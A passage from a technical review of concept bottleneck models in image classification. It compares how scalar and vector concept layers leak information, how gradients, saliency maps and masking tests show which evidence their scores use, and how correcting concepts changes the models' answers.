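The models also differed in their training settings. The concept loss had a weight of 3 in the scalar model and 1 in the vector model, and only the vector model was trained with random interventions. A heavier concept loss usually reduces leakage, so part of the contrast may come from these settings.

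The probes on rounded scores show where each model's extra information is. With per-image labels, a probe on the scalar model's yes-or-no predictions reaches 52.1 percent accuracy, compared with 37.5 percent for a probe on the true annotations, so the concept predictions themselves contain extra species information. A probe on the vector model's yes-or-no predictions reaches 38.8 percent, about the same as one on the true annotations, but probes on its exact scores and its vectors reach 52.2 and 68.6 percent. Someone who read only the vector model's list of present and absent concepts would miss much of the information behind its answer.

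Two methods can be equally accurate and still give different answers, so the researchers also compared individual predictions. They rounded the vector model's concept scores for each photograph and picked the species whose concept profile differed least from the rounded scores. With per-species labels, this species matched the model's own answer for 79.5 percent of the photographs. For the rest, the displayed concepts were closest to a species the model did not name.

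### Where the scores get their species information

A model whose answer depends only on its concept scores may still compute those scores from the wrong evidence. To test this, the researchers trained models on the per-species concept labels alone and varied how much of the image each feature could cover. One was a standard network whose features can draw on most or all of the photograph. The others were BagNets, in which each feature depends on one small square patch. Each concept's score was its best match anywhere in the image, and a linear probe then predicted the species from the scores.

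| Area each feature can use | Species accuracy of probe | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 72.1 | 95.8 | 92.9 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 42.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 32.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 15.9 | 76.2 | 74.0 |

Each model passes the same 112 scores to the probe, so width is constant, but the probe's accuracy varies from 16 to 72 percent. The amount of species information in a scalar layer evidently depends heavily on how the encoder computes the scores.

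*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* attributes most of the difference between 72 and 43 percent to evidence outside the local patch, such as other parts of the bird or the background. But smaller patches also made the concepts harder to recognise, so some of the lost species information may have come from the concepts themselves. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the area its features cover. They also compare the 43 percent with the 37.5 percent from true annotations, but those annotations were per image, and with per-image labels the same patch model gave only 25 percent.

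In the model with 33-pixel patches, joint training, which adds the task loss, made the scores more useful for identifying species but less accurate as measures of the concepts they are named after. The probe's accuracy rose from 43 to 55 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent.

Concept accuracy can also stay almost the same when species accuracy falls sharply. A separate test on a standard concept bottleneck model removed differences in the strength of the image features and the concept weights, keeping only their directions. Concept accuracy moved from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent. The strength of the response had apparently helped to identify the species. Restricting the scores to a narrow range may also have made the label predictor harder to train.

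Small patches make it possible to trace each score to a place in the image. This also showed that, with per-species labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts elsewhere on the bird. Scores peaked near the right part 80 percent of the time for head and bill concepts, but only 18 percent of the time for body concepts. Per-species labels give every photograph of a species the same concepts, so a head that identifies the species also predicts its belly colour. With per-image labels, the figures were 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body.

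### Blurring the evidence for a concept

The vector model has no comparable map from scores to places in the image, so the researchers tested it by blurring parts of the bird. If the photograph shows a red belly, blurring the belly should lower the red belly score more than blurring a random area does.

Blurring the relevant part lowered the vector model's score for the affected concept by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was 0.017 more than with a random blur and 0.003 more than with a blur over an unrelated part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases, and even then a user watching the belly score would have seen almost no change in it.

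The model with 33-pixel patches behaved differently, with its scores falling by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1 and its answer changing in 29.1 percent of cases. The researchers warn against comparing the two models' raw numbers because their networks, image cropping and score scales differ.

This is good evidence that the vector model's scores depend little on the parts they describe. It is weaker evidence that the changed answers bypassed the scores, because the test tracked one concept at a time. Blurring the belly may have changed the answer by altering the scores for several other concepts. The researchers also report no rate of changed answers for random blurs, so some of the 19.4 percent may reflect a general sensitivity to blurring.

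The test also does not show that vectors cause the problem, because it did not include the scalar model built on the same network. Scalar scores can be just as unresponsive. Label-free models use one number per concept, and the audit cites a finding from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* that their concept scores kept 87 to 90 percent of their value when the region showing the concept was deleted.

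### Measuring leakage directly

Leakage scores measure the extra information in the concept layer without measuring how accurately a particular model predicts the answer. Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task and interconcept scores, defined earlier, were close to zero for hard models on every dataset tested, as they should be under the researchers' definition.

To check that the scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues trained many scalar models with different weights on the concept loss. They compared each model's leakage with the accuracy it lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones. The concepts-task score correlated with this loss at 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets, and at 0.72 on CUB. The interconcept score usually correlated more weakly.

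Experiments by Parisini and colleagues point to several causes of leakage besides width. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and making the task too complex for a linear label predictor increased it in 7 of 9. Models that passed on logits also leaked more than models that passed on probabilities. They describe logits as more expressive, but a logit and its probability can carry the same information, so the difference must come from what training puts into them or from how well the estimator measures it. In either case, leakage changed while the number of values per concept stayed at one.

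Debole and colleagues measure leakage by comparing pairs of linear classifiers. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, then train one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values. Concepts that are nearly unrelated to the answer should be of little use for predicting it, so an advantage for the predicted values suggests that they carry information beyond the concepts themselves. To get the leakage score, they average this advantage as they add concepts to the list, counting only positive differences, and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

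### What happens in vectors

Leakage is harder to compare across widths because estimates of mutual information have biases that depend on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore consider it invalid to subtract an estimate for a yes-or-no concept from one for a 16-number vector. Their standard leakage scores require this subtraction, so for concept embedding models they instead estimate the information each vector carries about the answer, as a share of the answer's total uncertainty, and compare vector models only with one another.

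Among those models, task accuracy rose with how much information the vectors carried about the answer, but not with concept accuracy. This suggests that the vector models succeed largely because of information beyond the concepts. However, this is a correlation across trained models, so it doesn't show what information any one label predictor uses.

Parisini and colleagues also found that stronger concept supervision did not remove interconcept leakage from the vectors. In scalar models, a heavier concept loss generally reduced leakage until the weight became so high that training suffered. In vector models, it made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others. Some of this is expected when concepts are correlated, because a vector that represents red belly well also helps predict red breast. The measure used for vectors doesn't subtract this overlap.

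Meanwhile, leakage in the displayed probabilities fell, which Parisini and colleagues interpret as information moving from the scores into the vectors. The CUB probes fit that interpretation. The vector model's rounded scores held about as much species information as the true annotations, while its vectors held far more. If this is right, a wide model can appear to leak less than a narrow one to someone who examines only its scores.

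They call another effect alignment leakage. A correct intervention selects whichever vector ("present" or "absent") matches the truth, so training with interventions can reward the encoder for putting more information about the answer into that vector than into the other. If the photograph shows a cardinal, the "present" vector for its crest may contain detailed information about the species, while the "absent" vector contains little. The effect appeared on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on the three other datasets tested.

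None of this directly estimates how much more a vector model leaks than a scalar one. *Measuring What Matters* reports higher leakage scores for the vector model, but they come from a single run and don't provide a reliable estimate either. If the calculation used the displayed probabilities, it left out the vectors that the label predictor receives. If it used the vectors, it may have the bias that Parisini and colleagues describe.

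### Fewer concepts and more leakage

Simulations by Makonnen and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since leakage estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. They suggest this may be because a layer with limited capacity has more potential for leakage. If so, narrowing a layer could increase leakage.

The leakage estimate comes from two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other from both the true and the predicted concepts. The estimated leakage is how much lower the second classifier's average log loss is than the first's. It should fall as the true concepts in the simulation capture more of the input, and it generally did. The result depended on the type of classifier, though. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though mutual information cannot be negative.

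Leakage is also harder to estimate when there are more concepts. The classifier that uses both sets has 100 inputs with 50 concepts and 400 inputs with 200, but no more examples to learn from. It may therefore miss more of the leakage with 200 concepts, which would lower the estimate even if the true amount were the same. Also, a formula generated the "predicted" concepts, so there was no encoder that training could have led to pass extra information through a narrow layer.

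Makonnen and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with trained scalar models on synthetic data. Leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss increased, regardless of the number of concepts, which agrees with Parisini and colleagues' results for scalar models. The two papers are also compatible on the effect of short concept lists. A model with too few concepts can leak more because its scores carry the missing information, but that is no reason to expect less leakage from using more numbers to represent each concept.

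### A missing concept that the model hardly uses

With real datasets, researchers can rarely tell what information a concept list lacks. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using images of fictional robots, which a known rule divides into two types according to their body parts. The rule depends partly on whether the feet are pointed or flat. The feet come in ten shapes, but only six appear in the training images, and the concept list names only those six. In the test images, 40 percent of the robots have one of the other four shapes. For these robots, every foot concept is false, so the list doesn't indicate whether the feet are pointed.

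The researchers trained a concept embedding model and probed its foot vectors. A probe trained on some of the robots with unfamiliar feet and tested on others could tell pointed from flat feet at least 99 percent of the time, so the vectors contained the missing concept. But a probe trained on the familiar shapes and tested on the unfamiliar ones was right between 30 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run, so the vectors represented the unfamiliar feet differently from the familiar ones.

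The label predictor had also learned only from familiar shapes, and it had similar trouble with unfamiliar ones. It correctly classified 90 to 91 percent of the robots with familiar feet, but only 71 to 83 percent of those with unfamiliar feet. In one run, the first probe was right every time, yet the label predictor's output differed between pointed and flat unfamiliar feet by an average of only 0.1 logits, compared with 8.4 for familiar feet.

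A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the probed information, whether that information is about the concepts or is the surplus in a wide layer. The vectors contained exactly the information missing from the concept list, but the model gained little from it.

### Why a model that ignores its concepts can have no leakage

The energy-based model mentioned earlier has near-zero leakage by both measures in the same benchmark, but that doesn't make it the most faithful to its concepts. Until someone intervenes, it predicts the robot's type and the concept scores separately, both from an encoding of the image. Since the type prediction doesn't depend on the scores, putting extra information into them would not improve it.

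The definition of leakage allows this because it involves only the predicted concepts, the true concepts and the true answer, not the label predictor. Two models could share an encoder, with one basing its answer on the concept scores and the other on the image alone, and they would have the same leakage score, concept accuracy, recall and AUC.

A model can also avoid leakage by recognising no concepts. If it gives every concept a score of 0.1 in every image, the scores contain no information about the answer. The difference between predicted and true information is then zero or negative, and Parisini and colleagues' formula counts negative values as zero. With 10 of 100 concepts present, this model would have 90 percent concept accuracy and perfect leakage scores, and only its recall of zero would show that it had found none of the 10.

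## What gradients and causal effects show

Leakage scores don't take the label predictor into account, so they can't show which information it uses. Gradients and causal effects can, because both measure how the model's output changes when something earlier in the model changes. A gradient is the change in output divided by the change that caused it, when that change is tiny. If brightening one pixel by 0.001 raises the model's score for "cardinal" by 0.002, the gradient of that score with respect to the pixel is 2.

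### Two routes from the image to the answer

In a concept embedding model, the label predictor receives the mixture $\hat c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$, where $p$ is the displayed score and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the "present" and "absent" vectors. Let $x$ be one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The score and both vectors depend on $x$, so the product rule gives

$$\frac{d\hat c}{dx} = (c^+ - c^-)\,\frac{dp}{dx} \;+\; p\,\frac{dc^+}{dx} + (1-p)\,\frac{dc^-}{dx}$$

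The first term is the route through the score, where $x$ changes $p$ and so shifts the mixture from one vector towards the other. The other two terms are the route around the score, where $x$ changes the vectors while their proportions stay the same. Multiplying each term by the label predictor's weights and summing over the concepts gives the effect of each route on the answer.

A scalar bottleneck has only the first route, because its two "vectors" are the constants 1 and 0. A layer with sixteen numbers per concept also has only the first route if it uses the same two vectors for every photograph. The second route comes from vectors that vary with the photograph, however many numbers each vector contains.

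As an illustration with invented numbers, let $c^+ = (1, x)$ and $c^- = (0, x)$, so the mixture is $(p, x)$. The label predictor computes 0.5 times the first component plus 3 times the second, and $dp/dx = 0.2$. The gradient of the answer is then

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 1 = 0.1 + 3 = 3.1$$

Only 0.1 of the 3.1, about 3 percent, passes through the score. Someone watching the score would see it rise with the answer, but nearly all of the answer's change comes from a component that the score doesn't affect. Without the second component, the score's share would be 100 percent. Even then, $p$ could carry unnamed information, like the crest score that distinguished cardinals from jays.

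### When gradient shares mislead

A score can decide the answer even when the gradient through it is almost zero. If $p$ comes from a logit, its slope with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.0009 at a logit of 7 or −7. In the earlier crest example, the "present" vector added 2 to the cardinal's lead and the "absent" vector subtracted 1. Moving the logit from −7 to 7 changes the lead by almost 3, but the gradient through the score is close to zero at both ends. Such extreme scores occur in practice. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that, in a standard concept bottleneck model, photographs with stronger image features also tended to have more concepts with saturated scores (a correlation of 0.575).

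The routes can also cancel. If the score route contributes 3 and the other route −2.9, the total is 0.1 and the score's share of it is 3,000 percent. Using absolute values gives a more sensible 51 percent, but hides that the routes oppose each other.

Gradient shares also depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose one input affects the answer only through the score, with a gradient of 0.1, and another bypasses the score, with a gradient of 3. Measuring the first input in units ten times as large raises its gradient to 1 and the score's share from 3 to 25 percent, although the model is the same. A gradient share is therefore more useful for flagging a problem with one prediction than for rating a whole model.

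### Gradients with respect to a concept

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, asked a related question about ordinary networks that have no concept layer: how much does the answer change per unit of change in a concept? An earlier method, concept activation vectors, represents each concept as a straight direction in one of the network's layers and measures the answer's slope along it. Bai and colleagues allow the concept to be any smooth function $g$ of the input. For an answer $f$ and a single concept, their measure is

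$$\text{CG} = \frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla f}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}$$

This measures how much the answer changes under the smallest input change that would raise the concept by one unit, treating both the concept and the answer as locally linear functions of the input.

The measure doesn't separate the two routes. In the illustration above, calculating it at the input gives 3.1 / 0.2 = 15.5, because the only way to raise the score there is to raise $x$, which also changes the second component. Calculating it at the mixed vector gives 0.5, which is the effect of changing the score alone. Both numbers are correct, but only the second describes dependence on the score. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the layer, and suggest using the latest layer from which a network can still predict the concepts accurately.

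They tested the measure on CUB by ranking the 112 concepts for each photograph and counting how many of the bird's true concepts were in the top 30. With one common image network, the figure was 98 percent, compared with 73 percent for concept activation vectors. The top-ranked concepts therefore tend to be present in the bird. This is weak evidence that the classifier uses them, because a ranking based only on which concepts are present would do even better while ignoring the classifier.

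A concept's gradient also depends on whether the other concepts stay fixed. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the answer is $x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts are $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. The concepts' gradients are about 1 and 1.1 when calculated separately, but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly, so that each concept changes while the other stays fixed. On CUB, the joint calculation put only 31 percent of the true concepts in the top 30, compared with an average of 27 percent for a random ranking. Bai and colleagues therefore prefer the separate calculation, which agrees better with human labels, but it can attribute the effects of overlapping concepts to the concept being measured.

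A scalar layer avoids some of these difficulties because the concept scores are the label predictor's only inputs. In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) look for small sets of concepts that preserve a model's predictions. They rank concepts by the average size of the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each concept score. With a linear label predictor, that gradient is the concept's weight.

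### Saliency maps

Many saliency maps use gradients to indicate which pixels a concept score depends on. For a concept embedding model, a map of the crest score shows only $dp/dx$, so it would look the same no matter how much the crest's vectors depended on the rest of the photograph.

Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for scalar models on CUB. They mainly used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph and is therefore less affected by saturation. In the examples they show, the map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for leg colour. This happened with joint training and also with independent training, in which the task loss does not reach the encoder.

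Margeloiu and colleagues also measured how strongly each concept influenced the predicted species, and compared the sequential and joint models with a label predictor trained and run on the true concepts. Agreement with that predictor, measured by $R^2$ (where 1 is a perfect match), was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They take this as a sign that predicted concepts act as proxies for the species. But CUB's concepts overlap so much that two label predictors could weight them quite differently and both be sound.

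*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) later reported that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps, so a map that highlights the right part may look similar for unrelated concepts. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) objects that these studies used per-species labels, so the maps may reveal more about CUB than about concept models in general. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

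Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, compared widths directly on six datasets, using scalar, vector and minimal models built on the same image network. For each concept present in an image, they used a gradient method called Grad-CAM to find the location that most influenced the concept's score. The location counts as a hit if a 90-by-90-pixel window around it touches the part that shows the concept. They also trained their own scalar model with and without extra losses that use outlines or locations of the relevant parts. The table gives hit rates in percent. The last two columns come from single training runs.

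| Dataset | Scalar, sequential | Scalar, joint | Vector | Minimal | Yan, no part losses | Yan, part losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 52.0 | 45.1 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 39.9 | 83.6 |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 55.7 | 59.5 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI (monuments) | 64.5 | 49.5 | 62.4 | 58.5 | 49.2 | 91.3 |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 88.2 | 69.7 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 33.2 | 99.6 |
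| CUB | 56.2 | 53.1 | 47.2 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 98.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 85.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 64.8 | 99.9 |

Width has no consistent effect on the hit rate. The vector model beats the joint scalar model on four datasets and loses on two, and it is slightly ahead of the sequential model on three and behind on three. Training the model on where to look has a far larger effect, raising the hit rate by 35 to 81 points without changing the number of values per concept. A standard measure of how well the model predicts concepts changes by at most 2.5 points, so good concept predictions are a poor guide to where their evidence comes from. Models trained with outlines or locations on only 5 percent of the images still beat every other model on every dataset.

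The large gain comes partly from the training and scoring methods, since one of the extra losses trains almost exactly the map that Grad-CAM displays, and the large window accepts near misses. Yan and colleagues therefore also removed the relevant part from the image. This lowered the concept's response by an average of 0.2 to 3.3 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing another part lowered it by at most 0.2. Without the loss that trains this behaviour, removing the relevant part lowered the response by only 0.1 to 0.8.

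### Changing the rest of the image

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, asked the reverse question, whether a concept score stays the same when the rest of the image changes. They used three tests. The first searches for the change outside the concept's region that most alters the concept's score. The second compares real images that share the concept's true value but differ in other ways. The third blacks out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.

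The artificial images have fixed positions, each containing a triangle or a square chosen independently, so one position provides no information about another. Scalar models recognised every shape perfectly, but changing pixels elsewhere in the image could move a seven-layer model's score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth affected this sensitivity even when the number of parameters, or the area each feature could draw on, stayed the same. A model can therefore be sensitive to irrelevant pixels even when the training data contain no shortcut. However, the search for these pixel changes allows very unnatural ones, unlike those usually found in real images.

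Vector models seemed to do better on this test. The largest change averaged 1.00 for the seven-layer scalar model, 0.72 for a concept embedding model and 0.64 for a probabilistic version that represents each concept as a distribution over vectors. Raman and colleagues recommend models with greater representational capacity partly for this reason. Their masking results, which give the average change in a concept's score, are less favourable to vectors.

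| Images | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Scalar | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial | Vector | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Artificial | Probabilistic vector | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Scalar | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Vector | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic vector | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Scalar | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Vector | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic vector | 0.024 | 0.008 |

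A good concept score should change a lot in the first case and little in the second. On the artificial images, the scalar model comes close to this, while the vector models respond almost equally to both masks. (These rows need some caution because, according to the paper's caption, the researchers skipped masking on these images.) On CUB, no model distinguishes the two regions. The vector models' scores change less for both regions, including the relevant one. The CUB audit interprets the small changes as insensitivity to the region that shows the concept, which fits its own blurring test.

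More varied training data helped. When scalar models saw more combinations of concepts in training, their scores varied less between images that shared a concept's true value. Raman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why correlated concepts are a problem. Suppose $s$ clues from other concepts each occur with probability at least $\beta$, and each predicts the target concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Then some predictor can recognise the target, without looking at it, with an error of at most

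$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the probability that none of them is present. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.3$ and ten clues, the bound is about 5 percent. When a substitute is this good, the concept loss alone does little to make an encoder use the real evidence instead.

### From tiny changes to whole swaps

The two-route split also has an exact version for finite changes, which avoids the problem of saturated scores. Let A and B be two photographs. The change in the mixed vector between them is

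$$\hat c_B - \hat c_A = (p_B - p_A)(c^+_A - c^-_A) \;+\; p_B\,(c^+_B - c^+_A) + (1-p_B)(c^-_B - c^-_A)$$

The first term measures the effect of changing only the score, and the rest measures the effect of then changing the vectors. If the score goes from 0.001 to 0.999, the first term covers that whole change, even though the gradient is close to zero at both ends. Changing the vectors first generally gives a different split.

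If the label predictor is linear and the score is the mediator, the first term is the indirect effect and the rest is the direct effect. Rountree and colleagues use the whole vector as the mediator, so they count everything on the right-hand side as passing through the concept. Their results show whether training can make answers depend on the right vectors, which is a weaker requirement than making them depend on the displayed scores.

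### Training vectors to mediate

Their model, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), is built around a frozen network that already performs the task. An encoder turns the frozen network's last layer into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent how it appears. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors and computes the answer from them alone. A vector of zeros adds nothing to that average but still takes up some of the weight.

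One task is to imitate the controls of an aircraft following another. The four concepts are lead pursuit (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft), lag pursuit (the nose points behind it), climb and dive. At any time, exactly one of lead and lag pursuit is true, and exactly one of climb and dive. Training starts with the usual task and concept losses, then adds three main losses that change the concept vectors and compare the outputs.

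- The necessity loss takes a concept that is absent and replaces its vector with one typical of the concept being present. It penalises any change in the output. A separate generative model supplies the replacement vectors.
- The sufficiency loss starts with every vector at zero and measures what each present concept adds by itself. The sum of these contributions should reproduce the correct output.
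- The independence loss penalises interactions, so that the separate contributions of all the concepts add up to their combined effect.

Write $h$ for the attention layer, $M$ for all the vectors together and $\Delta_j$ for the change in output when only concept $j$'s vector is switched on from zero. The last two aims are then

$$h(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \Delta_j = Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(M) - h(0) = \sum_{j} \Delta_j$$

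where $Y$ is the correct output. An optional fourth loss stops one present concept from doing all the work.

The aims partly conflict. If contributions were always additive, inserting a typical "climb" vector would move the controls during a dive just as it does during a climb, but the necessity loss requires the controls to stay still during the dive. One way to satisfy both aims is to insert a different "climb" vector during a dive from those that occur during real climbs. The vector would then have to encode information about the situation as well as whether the concept is present, and a single number has little room for both.

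### Results with and without the losses

Rountree and colleagues report the share of the measured effect that comes from the vectors of concepts that are present. The second task is a driving game in which exactly one of "straight", "left" and "right" is true. The table compares the same architecture trained with and without the extra losses. It gives means over ten training runs with 95 percent confidence intervals. Task error is the mean squared error of the model trained with the extra losses.

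| Task | Numbers per concept | Share without losses (%) | Share with losses (%) | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 16 | 89.2 ± 7.5 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 0.123 |
| Aircraft | 1 | 70.8 ± 11.9 | 69.9 ± 11.2 | 0.412 |
| Driving | 16 | 63.5 ± 9.0 | 75.3 ± 3.8 | 0.0025 |
| Driving | 1 | 90.0 ± 5.5 | 92.4 ± 2.7 | 0.0420 |

The losses raised the present concepts' share of the effect by 8 and 12 points in the two wide models, with almost no change in concept accuracy or task error. The intervals with and without the losses just overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Scalar models gained little or nothing. Width alone had no consistent effect on the share, which was higher for the wide model on the aircraft task but lower on the driving task. Wide representations can evidently be trained to mediate better by this measure without losing accuracy.

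The architecture mattered at least as much as the losses. An earlier scalar design, trained without the losses, had shares of 50 percent on the aircraft task and 33 percent on the driving task, about what an even spread over all the concepts would give. On the driving task, giving that design 16 numbers per concept raised the share to 43 percent, and adding the losses raised it to 52 percent.

Rountree and colleagues also report a share of 91 percent on CUB, against 42 percent for a standard concept bottleneck model. They describe this as a comparison of architectures, since neither model used the extra losses. But the models also differed in the weight of the concept loss, which was 1 in theirs and 0.01 in the standard one. The test also sets each concept to "absent", which changes almost nothing in their model if the concept's value is already near zero. Both models used one number per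 concept, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of width.

### What the share measures

To calculate the share, Rountree and colleagues take similar situations that differ in one pair of concepts, such as lead pursuit and lag pursuit while the aircraft climbs. They copy the concept vectors from one situation into the other, one group at a time, and average the change in output over every possible order. On the aircraft task, they count a vector's effect only in comparisons where its own concept keeps the same label. The share is not the part of the answer that depends on whether the named concepts are present.

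The "climb" vector's effect is therefore the change it causes when the pursuit changes and the aircraft climbs in both cases. This effect would be zero if the vector recorded only that the aircraft was climbing. The measure may pick up a legitimate detail, such as how steeply the aircraft climbs, or it may pick up information about the pursuit. A share of 97 percent means most of this extra influence comes from concepts that are present, but it doesn't show how large the influence is compared with the effect of the concept labels themselves. The driving figures differ slightly because the concept that is present always belongs to the pair that changes, so its effect includes its own change of label.

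The absence of a direct route does little to guarantee that a prediction depends on the real concepts, as a placebo test showed. The researchers added a meaningless extra concept to the aircraft model, with 16 numbers like the others. Without the extra losses, the placebo's vector carried 98 percent of the measured effect, even though the model recognized the real concepts as well as before and every part of the answer still passed through the concept layer. With the losses, the placebo's share fell to 28 percent. Errors in the concept labels also weakened the result. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the share for present concepts fell from 97 to 72 percent, while concept accuracy fell by only a few tenths of a point.

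The losses also allow leakage inside the vector of a real concept. In the driving game, the direction of the "left" vector could encode the exact steering, throttle and brake commands, while its length correctly showed that the car was turning left. That vector alone would reproduce the right output, and the other vectors would add nothing, so the sufficiency and independence losses would both be zero. The wide driving model's error was about one seventeenth of the scalar model's. Some of that improvement may come from the wide model's more flexible attention layer, but its vectors probably also carry details of the manoeuvre that "left" doesn't name. The direction is meant to carry such details, but they are leakage for someone who sees only the word "left".

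## Whether correcting a concept changes the answer

A direct way to test whether a label predictor uses its concepts is to correct them and see whether the answers improve. Researchers usually replace a growing share of a trained model's predicted concepts with the true values, often in random order, and plot accuracy on test photographs after each step as an intervention curve. On CUB they usually correct a whole group at once, such as all the bill shapes, because the options within a group exclude one another.

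### Rising, flat and falling curves

A rising curve shows that the concept values influence the answer and that the true values help on average. A flat curve is harder to interpret. The label predictor may not use the concepts, the predicted concepts may already have been right, or the mistakes may involve concepts that don't separate the likely species. Corrections may also fix some answers and spoil as many others.

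Correcting concepts can even lower the label predictor's accuracy, although each correction makes the displayed concepts more accurate. In the earlier four-species example, a label predictor could identify every bird from its exact crest score. Correcting the crest sets that score to 1 for cardinals and jays and to 0 for tanagers and crows. The two species in each pair then have the same score, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent. The predictions had depended heavily on the exact crest score, but not on whether the bird had a crest.

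*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which correcting a model's concepts made it less accurate. The task was FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The eight concepts are broad categories such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a linear classifier given the true concepts is right only 60 percent of the time. A jointly trained scalar model reached 91 percent, but its accuracy fell to about 60 percent as the researchers corrected more of its concepts.

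Part of a fall can also come from how researchers insert the true values. Kalampalikis and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each concept's activations for "absent" and "present", and the resulting combination of values may never have occurred in the label predictor's training. The FashionMNIST result is still convincing evidence of leakage, because the model started 31 points above the level that the true concepts support and ended near that level.

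### Overwriting a number and swapping a vector

Correcting a scalar concept removes leakage because it overwrites the only number that represents the concept. In a concept embedding model, a correction selects a vector that still varies with the photograph. If the "present" vector for the crest differs between jays and cardinals, a vector model in the four-species example could stay at 100 percent accuracy after the correction that cut the scalar model's accuracy to 50 percent.

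Correcting every concept therefore tests different things in the two designs. In a scalar model, the label predictor then receives only the true concept values, so accuracy shows how well it uses them. In a vector model, the label predictor also receives any other information the vectors hold, so high accuracy after full correction may come from the concepts, the additional information or both.

Width is a poor predictor of whether correcting concepts improves a model's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga compared several designs on the shortened CUB list of 22 concepts. Concept embedding models, which pass on 352 numbers in this setting, improved with corrections only when trained with random interventions. A model with a side channel of 500 numbers and a jointly trained scalar model that passed on 22 logits did not improve. With the full list of 112 concepts, all of these models improved, although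 the embedding model trained without random interventions improved very little.

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage should be controlled rather than eliminated, since models with incomplete concept sets need some extra information to be accurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack without taking over their role. Suppose a correction changes one part of each concept's representation, $\bar C_i$, and leaves a residual, $R_i$, unchanged. Let $R$ be all the residuals together, $\hat C_{-i}$ the representations of all the other concepts, and $C_{-i}$ their true values. Benign leakage then has two conditions.

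**Sufficiency** means that the residuals hold everything the photograph reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

**Localization** means that the part changed by a correction adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would:

$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Four equally common species can illustrate what the conditions rule out: the cardinal (crested, red), the pyrrhuloxia (crested, grey), the summer tanager (no crest, red) and the mockingbird (no crest, grey). Crest is the only named concept, and it supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the species. If the residual records only whether the bird is red or grey, it supplies the other bit. The crest still adds one bit to what the residual provides, so both conditions hold.

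Now suppose the residual records the species itself. Sufficiency still holds, because the residual again supplies the one bit that the crest lacks. But someone who has this residual learns nothing more from the crest, so localization fails. A label predictor could predict the species perfectly without using the crest.

The localization condition is weak when concepts overlap. If a bird's bill must have one of several listed shapes, knowing that it has none of the others determines whether it has the last one. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero, so a model can meet it even if the label predictor gets no information from that concept. Applying the condition to whole groups of concepts would avoid this problem.

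### Training on corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong answers given after every concept has been set to its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

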